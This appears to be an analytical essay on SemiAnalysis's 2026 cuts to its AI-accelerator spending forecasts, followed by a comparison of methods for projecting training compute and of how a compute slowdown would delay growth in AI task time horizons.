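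On 13 November 2026, eleven days after its previous release, SemiAnalysis sharply lowered its forecast of capital spending on AI accelerators for the years after 2026. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) gives most of the new figures. The earlier figures come from two Chinese news sites, 东方财富网 (*重磅报告突袭！GPU资本开支预测遭下调*, 2026) and 钛媒体 (*机构：将2028年全球AI加速器资本支出预期由1.04万亿美元下调至7580亿美元*), except the one for 2029, which is calculated from the reported 41% cut.

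| Year | Earlier forecast, $ billion | November forecast, $ billion | Earlier divided by November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | About 392 | 392 | 1.0 |
| 2027 | 775 | 627 | 1.2 |
| 2028 | 1,040 | 758 | 1.4 |
| 2029 | 1,350 | 796 | 1.7 |
| 2030 | 1,530 | 923 | 1.7 |

The earlier forecast already assumed a large slowdown, with spending almost doubling in 2027 and then growing more slowly each year. Carrying the 2027 growth rate forward would have given $6 trillion for 2030, four times SemiAnalysis's earlier figure and 6.5 times its new one. If the November forecast is right, the earlier one was about 70% too high for 2030, even though it allowed for slower growth.

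The cuts are larger for later years, probably because analysts can learn a lot from factory orders about the next year but almost nothing about 2030. Forecasts for later years depend on assumptions about how much AI developers will earn and what lenders will finance, and SemiAnalysis changed those assumptions.

#### Why SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast

SemiAnalysis gave three causes and considered the first two more important. Leading AI developers added less revenue in the third quarter of 2026 than before, so SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of their purchases to what their revenue could cover. Lenders and shareholders had also become more cautious, especially about projects without a contract from a large cloud company. Finally, the US midterm elections delayed 5.8 GW of data-centre capacity that builders had planned to open between mid-2027 and mid-2028. The first two causes are shocks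 to revenue and finance, which are at the start of the chain.

SemiAnalysis still expected developers to earn more than most other analysts predicted. It lowered its forecast partly because whether a project gets money depends on what the average investor expects. A developer whose revenue is about to surge may be unable to build if lenders don't expect the surge.

#### Lower prices and fewer chips

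Much of the November cut came from lower prices. SemiAnalysis cut its 2030 forecast for spending by 40%, but for the total silicon area of AI chips by only 15% and for HBM volume by 12%. It cut forecast silicon area for 2026–2030 by 17%. 钛媒体 describes the 17% as a cut in shipments, but the number of chips could change by a different percentage, since newer chips are often larger.

Forecast spending per unit of chip area in 2030 is about 30% lower than in the earlier forecast, because SemiAnalysis expected high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to become cheaper and Nvidia's profit margins to shrink. It cut the expected average price of Feynman, a future Nvidia chip, from about $110,000 to $98,000, and the price of the chip after that from $191,000 to $118,000.

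Even after the cut, SemiAnalysis expected chip area to grow 80% in 2028 and 57% in 2029, while spending grows only 21% and 5%. To maintain the recent growth in capacity purchases of about 2.5x a year, performance per unit of area would have to improve about 1.4x in 2028 and 1.6x in 2029. Growth in compute would probably slow, but by much less than growth in spending. A forecaster who saw only the spending figures would think that the expansion had nearly stopped in 2029.

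The power forecast fell by about a third. About 60% of the reduction for 2030 came from expecting future chips to draw less power than SemiAnalysis had assumed, so most of the reduction does not reflect fewer chips. The same revision therefore implies a different-sized slowdown for each of spending, power, chip area and memory.

#### Nvidia and Broadcom

The cuts were very uneven. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of Nvidia's computing revenue by 22% for 2027 and 66% for 2030. These percentages compare the new forecast with the old one, although some news reports presented the 66% as a coming fall in demand for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia sells more to small cloud companies that depend on outside finance.

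SemiAnalysis did not change its forecasts for Broadcom's shipments in 2026–2030 or Amazon's Trainium chips in 2027 and 2028. Broadcom designs chips with Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and it can guarantee the loans its customers take out for land, power and equipment. Broadcom's expected revenue still fell by 11%, because cheaper HBM lets it charge less for each chip. A forecaster who used Nvidia's sales to represent the whole industry would have greatly overstated the cut.

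#### The further cut in December

In December SemiAnalysis lowered its 2028 forecast again, from $758 billion to $590 billion, according to 金融界's *SemiAnalysis大幅下调2028年AI算力需求预测* (2026). It now expected companies to add 38 GW of AI computing capacity that year instead of 50.5 GW. Spending per gigawatt hardly changed, at about $15 billion, so this cut came almost entirely from forecasting fewer chips.

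OpenAI accounted for 6 GW of the reduction, including 1 GW of Google's TPUs and 2 GW of custom chips, so Broadcom's volumes probably fell as well. SemiAnalysis warned that OpenAI might have trouble paying its debts by 2028 and could start selling compute, but said a much stronger model could reverse this. Smaller cloud companies and other buyers accounted for 3.5 GW, Meta for 2 GW and Google for about 1 GW. The forecast for Anthropic stayed the same because it had raised money by listing its shares and earned a profit from running its models for customers.

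The December forecast puts 2028 spending below 2027 spending, but reports differ on how much. 金融界 gives $726 billion for 2027 and a fall of 19%. With November's 2027 figure of $627 billion, the fall would be 6%. 金融界 says the forecast excludes China, but that would make the 2027 figure smaller, so it can't explain the difference. SemiAnalysis may have raised its 2027 forecast after November, perhaps because buyers were taking deliveries earlier, or the two figures may count different equipment. Either way, the 38 GW added in 2028 would increase the compute stock substantially, even if it costs less than the previous year's addition.

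#### Evidence against the lower forecast

SemiAnalysis's revised figure is still a forecast, and the firm could have cut it too far. Analysts had spent three years raising their forecasts. *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026) cites a 2022 forecast that the semiconductor market would reach $1 trillion in 2030, a level it reached about four years early. SemiAnalysis also revised its 2028 figure twice within about a month, which suggests it could change again.

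Other analysts were more optimistic. The day before the November cut, Bernstein reported that analysts' average estimate of 2028 capital expenditure was about $1.6 trillion. Bernstein had made its own chip forecasts before the election and had not yet seen any change in demand. Tony Kim, who manages an AI fund at BlackRock, thought investors had overreacted and that share prices already reflected a 2027 peak in AI spending.

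The large cloud companies were also still building, and Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues found that they had never started construction on so much capacity. But most of those sites will open in 2027 and 2028, and the companies could leave some of them partly empty. 金融界 reports that Meta might cut its capital expenditure for 2028 by almost 40%. If it does, the construction starts of 2026 will have been a misleading guide to 2028.

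*SemiAnalysis重磅报告来袭！美国芯片或会过剩 已看到价格降温迹象* (马, 2026) reports SemiAnalysis's view that chipmakers would now have to compete more on price, energy efficiency and access to finance. SemiAnalysis did not interpret the November revision as a collapse in demand for compute. That interpretation is consistent with the small cut in chip area, but less so with the December forecast, in which buyers install a quarter less capacity.

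### Which figures change first

New revenue, borrowing costs and chip rental prices can change within weeks or months because nobody has to build anything first. Changes in them are the earliest signs of a slowdown, though each can be a false alarm.

SemiAnalysis tracks how much annualised revenue AI developers add each quarter. According to 金融界, developers added $35 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $33 billion in the third, and SemiAnalysis expected $20–25 billion in the fourth. A chart of total revenue would have shown little sign of this slowdown, because the total was still rising quickly. As with purchases and the stock, additions slow long before the total does. SemiAnalysis thought that the market for AI coding tools was becoming saturated and that falling prices were cancelling out growth in use. Token counts were still rising, so they would not have shown the slowdown either.

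Borrowing costs rose over the same period. A company building a cluster for Anthropic sold bonds with a 12% interest rate at 95% of their face value, which made the effective cost about 15%. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, faced a similar rate on unsecured bonds. Part of the increase was unrelated to AI, as the US government was paying more than 5% on ten-year debt. Whatever the cause, high rates make fewer data centres worth building.

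The rent for an AI chip depends on the current surplus or shortage of chips. Rents had risen about 30% by May 2026. 东方财富网 reports that by November SpaceX, which now owns xAI's data centres, had cut the price of small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips by 20–35%, and that Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on some older H200 chips. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, called SpaceX the first warning sign. But new US rules had restricted Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which could leave more for American customers. Rents can fall because more chips are available, which doesn't mean that growth in compute is slowing.

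By contrast, Samsung was still raising its memory prices in December, by about 20% for the quarter, according to 金融界. A forecaster who relied on those prices would have seen no slowdown. Shortages of parts can last for months after demand for finished systems weakens, because factories are still filling earlier orders.

New leases and construction starts change next, when companies decide how much to build. They change too late to help predict a fall in revenue, but they can help predict lower capacity a year or two ahead. Chip sales change after that, then the compute stock, and finally the largest training runs.

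Early figures are also the noisiest, and capital expenditure dipped in 2023 just before the boom. One weak quarter of new revenue or a few cheaper chip rentals should therefore change a long-range projection only slightly.

### Electricity forecasts and duplicate requests

Some forecasters estimate future AI compute from the electricity that data centre developers have requested. These requests greatly exaggerate demand. A developer that wants one site may ask several utilities for power and build wherever it gets connected first. Others apply before they have land, money or a customer, because a place in the queue is cheap and might become valuable. If every developer applies to three utilities and half the projects never go ahead, requests will total six times the capacity that gets built.

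Requests for grid power in the United States passed a terawatt in 2026, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, enough for 20 years of worldwide data-centre construction at the record pace forecast for 2027. In Texas, the grid operator ERCOT was considering more than 410 GW of requests in April, although the state has never used more than about 85 GW at once. Data centres accounted for about 357 GW, or over 87% of the requests. Knuhtsen and colleagues classed 311 GW of that as "phantom" demand, which leaves around 46 GW, about one-eighth of the data-centre requests.

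Utilities' forecasts can be too high in total even though utilities do not simply add up every request. In 2025 the consultancy London Economics compared the forecasts with chip supply and found that the growth projected for regions covering 77% of the US power market would require 90% of the world's chip supply. If the rest of the country expected similar growth, the United States would need 117% of that supply, so the forecasts could not all come true, even if each seemed reasonable alone.

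The Southern Environmental Law Center paid for the study. It opposes many new gas plants, and lower demand forecasts would help its case. Utilities have the opposite incentive, because regulators generally let them earn a return on what they build. The study's comparison is simple enough to check.

Utilities could reply that London Economics, like most analysts in those years, underestimated future chip production. They could also point out that data centres contain ordinary servers, which need electricity but no AI chips, so the supply of AI chips does not strictly limit data centres' electricity demand.

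Figures from 2026 support the main finding but also show why the first reply matters. Patel expected nearly 50 GW of new data-centre capacity worldwide in 2027, about 35 GW (70%) of it in the United States. If the regions in the study received 77% of the American total, they would take 54% of the world's new capacity, far less than 90%. The projections could still come true if the world's chip supply were about 1.7 times as large as London Economics assumed. That seemed quite possible before the autumn of 2026, but SemiAnalysis's December forecast of 38 GW for 2028 makes it less likely.

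Forecasts of grid demand can be too high even if companies install all the expected chips. SemiAnalysis expects the US grid to gain barely 15 GW a year of capacity that operators can count on, rising to more than 20 GW by the end of the decade. Data centres cannot draw 35 GW of new power from that, so many will have to generate their own. A utility that counted one of these data centres as a future customer would overestimate its sales, and a forecaster who estimated compute from those sales would underestimate it.

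Duplicate requests can also make a boom appear to be collapsing. After Texas began requiring developers to prove they controlled their sites and pay a fee of at least $100,000, new speculative requests slowed. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported figures suggesting that around half of the US data-centre capacity planned for that year faced delay or cancellation. Knuhtsen and colleagues objected that most of the affected projects had never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. Over the previous six months, they had changed their own end-of-2026 forecast by about 1% for sites that the large cloud companies were building in North America, and by less than 5% for sites that others were building to lease.

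## Ways to build a slowdown into a projection

A compute forecast for 2030 that includes a slowdown depends on when growth starts to slow and how sharply. The table below compares four methods of projecting the largest training run four years ahead, to September 2030. All four start from GPT-6 Astra's training compute, which Our World in Data puts at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Method | Growth over four years | Largest run (FLOP) | Growth in the fourth year |
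|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 5x a year | 625-fold | 5.9 × 10²⁹ | 5x |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.8 | 45-fold | 4.2 × 10²⁸ | 1.9x |
| Input by input | 31-fold | 2.9 × 10²⁸ | 1.8x |
| Weighted mix (median) | 100-fold | 9.4 × 10²⁸ | 2x |

The estimate for Astra could be wrong by a factor of three or more, but that error would shift all four results equally.

### Constant growth

To make a constant-rate projection, a forecaster needs only a recent level of compute and a past growth rate, but must assume that whatever drove growth will keep rising as fast. Epoch AI's range of 4x to 6x growth a year compounds to between 256x and about 1,300x over four years. That range reflects only the difficulty of measuring past growth and leaves out the chance that the growth rate will change.

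The choice of years to measure can matter just as much. Epoch AI's trend for AI chips since 2022 is 3.3x a year, which gives 119-fold growth over four years. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* starts from 2024 and finds 2.5x a year, which gives 39-fold. Similarly, training compute has grown about 3x a year since GPT-4. A forecaster who extended that rate would project 81-fold growth over four years, less than the median of the weighted mix, without assuming any slowdown.

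A quick way to check a constant-rate projection is to work out what the projected compute would cost. Even if chips keep improving 1.49x a year, a developer that spent $500 million on a run in 2026 would have to spend more than $60 billion on one in 2030.

### Damped growth

Applied to the logarithm of compute, Gardner and McKenzie's damped trend gives

growth in year k = 5^(φᵏ)

With φ at 0.8, annual growth falls from 5x to 3.6x in the first year, then to 2.8x, 2.3x and 1.9x over the next three years. Small changes in φ have large effects on the projection.

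| φ | Growth over four years | Growth in the fourth year | Total growth, however long it continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625-fold | 5x | No limit |
| 0.95 | 291-fold | 3.7x | 19 trillion-fold |
| 0.9 | 146-fold | 2.9x | 2 million-fold |
| 0.8 | 45-fold | 1.9x | 625-fold |
| 0.7 | 17-fold | 1.5x | 43-fold |
| 0.5 | 4.5-fold | 1.1x | 5-fold |

Past growth helps little in choosing φ, so a forecaster can choose it to match the growth they expect in a later year. Someone who expects growth of 2x in the fourth year would set φ to about 0.81. The value also depends on the length of the time step, because a φ of 0.8 per year is equivalent to about 0.95 per quarter.

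A damped trend eventually stops growing, which is hard to defend for compute. With φ at 0.8, the largest training run would never exceed 625 times Astra's, even if chips kept improving for decades. A forecaster can avoid this ceiling by damping only the growth that doesn't come from price-performance. If price-performance keeps improving 1.49x a year and φ applies only to the rest, compute grows 86-fold over four years, compared with 45-fold when φ applies to all growth.

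The method also lowers projected growth from the first year, even when companies have already ordered the chips and half built the data centres for that year. If growth continued at 5x a year, the φ = 0.8 projection would be too low by a factor of 1.4 after one year and 14 after four.

### Input by input

Forecasters can instead project each source of growth separately and multiply the results. Dean (2025) did this in *Compute Forecast*, which accompanied *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress published in April 2025. Dean expected computing power per unit of chip area to improve 1.35x a year and the total area of AI chips produced to grow 1.65x a year. Together these give growth of about 2.25x a year, which would take the world's stock of AI compute from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027.

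Dean got the production figure by asking which part of the supply chain would run short first. AI chips used at most 3% of the most relevant production lines at TSMC in 2023, so silicon wafers were not yet a constraint. High-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that connects memory to the processor, were scarcer. Dean expected capacity for both to double each year, then divided that growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. Dean expected a wafer shortage to cut growth in chip production to around 1.25x a year after 2027.

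#### Checking the AI 2027 forecast

The table compares Dean's figures with the stock of chips sold, in millions of H100-equivalents. The stock figures for 2023 and 2024 are sums of Epoch AI's quarterly estimates. Those for 2026 and 2027 assume that sales grow 2.5x a year from about 13 million in 2025.

| End of year | Dean | Based on Epoch AI's data |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 2024 | 8.5 | 6.8 |
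| 2025 | 18 | 20 |
| 2026 | 40 | 53 |
| 2027 | 100 | 136 |

The forecast for the end of 2025 was only 10% too low, partly because two errors partly offset each other. Dean overestimated how many chips existed at the end of 2023 and underestimated how many chips companies would buy in 2025. The stock roughly tripled that year, while Dean had expected it to grow 2.1x. As the older chips became a smaller part of the total, the underestimate of growth mattered more, and the forecast for the end of 2026 looks about 25% too low.

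Other evidence from 2026 also suggests a stock above Dean's path. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that compute capacity grew 2.6x, enough to turn 20 million H100-equivalents into 52 million in a year. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that more than 60 large sites had a combined capacity of 12 million H100-equivalents in July, about 27% of the world's deployed compute. That implies a total of about 44 million, compared with under 30 million on Dean's path. This is only a rough check, because some of the sites counted were still under construction.

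Dean's figure of 18 million for the end of 2025 is higher than Epoch AI's estimate of the number of chips running, but Dean started from shipments, so it is fairer to compare it with the number of chips sold.

Dean's forecast of 100 million H100-equivalents for 2027 would be right if sales grew about 1.4x that year. The forecast will probably be too low, because SemiAnalysis's lowered November forecast has spending on accelerators growing 1.6x, without counting improvements in the chips. Dean also expected the leading AI company's compute to grow about 3.4x a year as its share of the total stock rose. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew 4.5x in a year, from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

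Even so, Dean's projection was much more accurate than a constant-rate projection would have been. On Epoch AI's figures, the stock grew 4.3x in 2024. Continuing at that rate gives 29 million for the end of 2025 and about 127 million for the end of 2026, which is 2.4 times too high. Dean's supply-chain analysis correctly ruled out another two years of growth at that rate, but somewhat overestimated the slowdown.

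#### From the stock to a training run

To project a single training run, the forecaster also needs its length and its share of the stock. On Dean's figures, companies add 60 million H100-equivalents in 2027. If annual additions then grow 1.25 × 1.35, or 1.69x, the stock reaches 660 million at the end of 2030, 16.5 times its level four years earlier. Dean expected the leading company's share to grow about 1.5x a year through 2027. Epoch AI expects training runs to stop getting longer around 2027, which leaves room for them to lengthen by perhaps a quarter. The largest run then grows by

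16.5 × 1.5 × 1.25 ≈ 31

The calculation assumes the largest run keeps the same share of its developer's chips. Dean expected training runs to get a smaller share as companies moved compute to experiments and to generating training data, which would lower the result. If the wafer shortage did not happen and production kept growing 1.65x a year, the largest run would grow 56-fold.

This method needs far more data than the others, including factory capacity, manufacturing yields and individual companies' plans, and much of that data comes from analysts' estimates. It fails when companies find a way around a bottleneck or when an input the forecaster left out runs short. For example, Dean's forecast does not limit how much lenders will finance, and finance was a main reason for SemiAnalysis's cuts.

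Projections based on physical limits can also rely heavily on judgement. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that AI data-centre capacity will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to 370 GW by 2031. It calculates that the machines that print the most advanced chips could in theory make enough for 780–870 GW over that period. The forecast is less than half that because of other bottlenecks, such as memory, whose effects are harder to calculate.

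### A weighted mix

A forecaster who doesn't know when the slowdown will happen can assign a probability to each possible date. In the example below, growth falls from 5x to 2x a year at one of four times, or not at all before 2030, and each of these five outcomes has a probability of 20%.

| When growth falls to 2x | Growth over four years |
|---|---|
| Immediately | 16-fold |
| After one year | 40-fold |
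| After two years | 100-fold |
| After three years | 250-fold |
| Not within four years | 625-fold |

Median growth is 100-fold, with a range of 16-fold to 625-fold and a mean of 206-fold. The median training run uses 9.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, with a range of 1.5 × 10²⁸ to 5.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Only this method directly shows how uncertain the forecaster is about the slowdown.

The probabilities are judgements, and they largely determine the result. Suppose we know only that the trend has lasted six years, and that today is equally likely to be any moment in its life. The chance that it lasts at least four more years is then 6/(6 + 4), or 60%, and the median becomes 625-fold. Evidence about finance, training time and the slow growth of the record since Grok 4 supports a probability well below 60%, but not an exact figure such as 20%. At 40%, with the remaining 60% spread evenly over the four dates, the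 median is 250-fold.

The median also depends on the growth rate after the slowdown. With equal probabilities, it would be 56-fold if spending stopped rising and growth fell to 1.5x, and 225-fold if growth fell only to 3x. Epoch AI instead used scenarios for this kind of uncertainty when it projected how many models would exceed various compute thresholds by 2030. It added a conservative and an aggressive scenario to its median one, varying both investment in the largest training run and the number of models.

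A mix can still give too narrow a range, because it contains only the outcomes the forecaster thought of. The example leaves out growth faster than 5x and a fall in the size of the largest run, and both have happened since 2010.

### Bending too early

As a small test of these methods, suppose a forecaster at GPT-4's release in March 2023 had believed that training compute was growing 5x a year. For Grok 4 in July 2025, the constant-rate projection would have been 1.7 times too high, and a damped trend with φ at 0.8 would have been 1.9 times too low. For Astra, the constant-rate projection would have been six times too high, the damped trend 1.5 times too low, and the median of the equal-weight mix 1.5 times too high. The constant rate was slightly better than the damped trend over two years and much worse over three and a half, but one series of uncertain estimates is not enough to determine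 which method is best.

Forecasters who watch for a slowdown may also mistake ordinary fluctuations for one. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in chip sales has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant. It may reflect a gap between generations of chips, since Nvidia had recorded no revenue from its new Rubin chips by the end of its July quarter. A forecaster who lowered the projected growth rate in response might have to raise it again within a few months.

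A forecaster could use known orders and construction to time the slowdown in the first year or two, when a damped trend slows too soon. The forecaster could then switch to a weighted mix for later years, when an input-by-input projection depends mostly on guesses about finance. Because larger projects have longer lead times, the mix can give slow growth a higher probability in those years.

### From compute to the length of tasks

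The choice of method also affects forecasts of AI capabilities. Whitfill and colleagues modelled the link between compute and time horizon. METR found that the time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

In the model, a system's time horizon depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Developers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. After a short adjustment,

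growth in algorithmic efficiency = (λ/β) × growth in experimental compute

Here λ measures how much additional experiments speed up progress, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. All growth rates are logarithmic. If compute for training and experiments grows at the same rate, then

growth in time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth in compute

The remaining term, ε, is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Because compute and time horizons had both grown at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues inferred that ε was constant. The time horizon's growth rate is then proportional to that of compute, so halving one halves the other.

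A slowdown in compute therefore delays milestones by

delay = years of progress left on the old trend × (old growth rate / new growth rate − 1)

If compute growth slows from 5x to 2x a year, its logarithmic rate falls by 57%, so each year of progress on the old trend takes 2.3 years. A milestone that was three years away when growth slowed would arrive four years late.

The table shows the results of applying this rule to the four compute projections, assuming that the time horizon doubles every seven months when compute grows 5x a year, and that compute for experiments grows as fast as training compute.

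| Compute projection | Growth in compute over four years | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 5x a year | 625-fold | 116-fold |
| Weighted mix (median) | 100-fold | 30-fold |
| Damped trend, φ = 0.8 | 45-fold | 17-fold |
| Input by input | 31-fold | 13-fold |

Starting from tasks that take a person one working day, the constant-rate projection reaches tasks of 116 working days after four years, and the damped trend reaches tasks of 17 working days.

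#### The seven-year delay

Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's past compute for research and training from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, leaving out compute for serving users. For future compute, they used OpenAI's spending projection up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025, and assumed that computing power per dollar would keep improving at its past rate.

The model delays month-long tasks by four years at 50% reliability and by seven years at 80% reliability. It delays week-long tasks at 50% reliability by only about two years.

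Much of the seven-year delay comes from years that OpenAI's projection does not cover. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029–2030 rate. This is also a constant-rate projection, but its rate comes from a year of slow growth. If growth recovered in the 2030s, the delay would be shorter.

OpenAI's plans have also changed since the original projection. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the company expected "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027, up from 1.9 GW in 2025. If that meant 12 GW, its capacity would grow 2.5x a year, down from 3x. SemiAnalysis's December forecast then cut OpenAI's expected 2028 additions by 6 GW. The slowdown could therefore still begin around 2028, as originally projected, but from a different level of compute.

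#### How well the evidence supports the model

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose developers used nearly the same algorithms for every size. They estimated most of the models' time horizons from other benchmarks. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation between sizes, or 95% after they adjusted for how efficiently the developers divided compute between model size and training data. The results cover about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two families.

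The largest models did slightly worse than a constant ε would imply. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for diminishing returns, the projected delay in AI completing week-long tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. Their main projection therefore understates the delays if returns to compute are diminishing and overstates them if returns are increasing.

#### Better algorithms and AI researchers

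The model assumes that compute, not labour, limits progress in algorithms. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. If that happened, a slowdown in compute could have little effect on capabilities.

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which researchers matter as well as compute. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year, halving the growth rate of compute cut growth in time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%, so human hiring does little to offset the slowdown. But AI systems could add research labour much faster. Under the same estimates, if compute growth halved from its past rate of about 3.3x a year, research labour would have to grow roughly 5.5x a year to offset the slowdown fully.

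AI use in research is growing faster than that, at least for now. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has been doubling about every month. But spending on agents is a poor measure of useful research, and people may still have to choose and check the experiments. The agents also run on the company's chips, so a shortage of compute would eventually limit AI labour too.

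That limit could be looser than it appears when compute is measured only in FLOP. Li found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6x. Companies could run many more AI researchers on newer chips even if growth in FLOP slowed, although experiments that train new models would benefit less.

#### Time horizons since 2025

Time horizons seem to have grown faster since Whitfill and colleagues made their forecast. Globaia, which compiles other organisations' data, gives a doubling time of four months in 2026. Other measures also suggest faster progress. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which Epoch AI said was above the trend for reasoning models before Astra.

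If METR's time horizons double every four months, they grow 8x a year, compared with 3.3x under the earlier seven-month trend. Until 2025, OpenAI's compute grew at almost the same rate as the time horizons, so the original model implies that compute must now be growing about 8x a year. If the leading companies' spending is rising 3x to 4x a year and chips improve 1.49x a year, their compute is growing about 4.5x to 6x a year. Faster compute growth could therefore explain part of the acceleration, and the rest would have to come from better algorithms or other changes outside the model.

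Faster progress also reduces how much a later slowdown delays a given capability. A system that could do one-day tasks in December 2026 would reach month-long tasks, about 21 working days, in mid-2029 if its time horizon doubled every seven months. If it doubled every four months, the system would reach them around May 2028, before a slowdown starting that year had much time to take effect.
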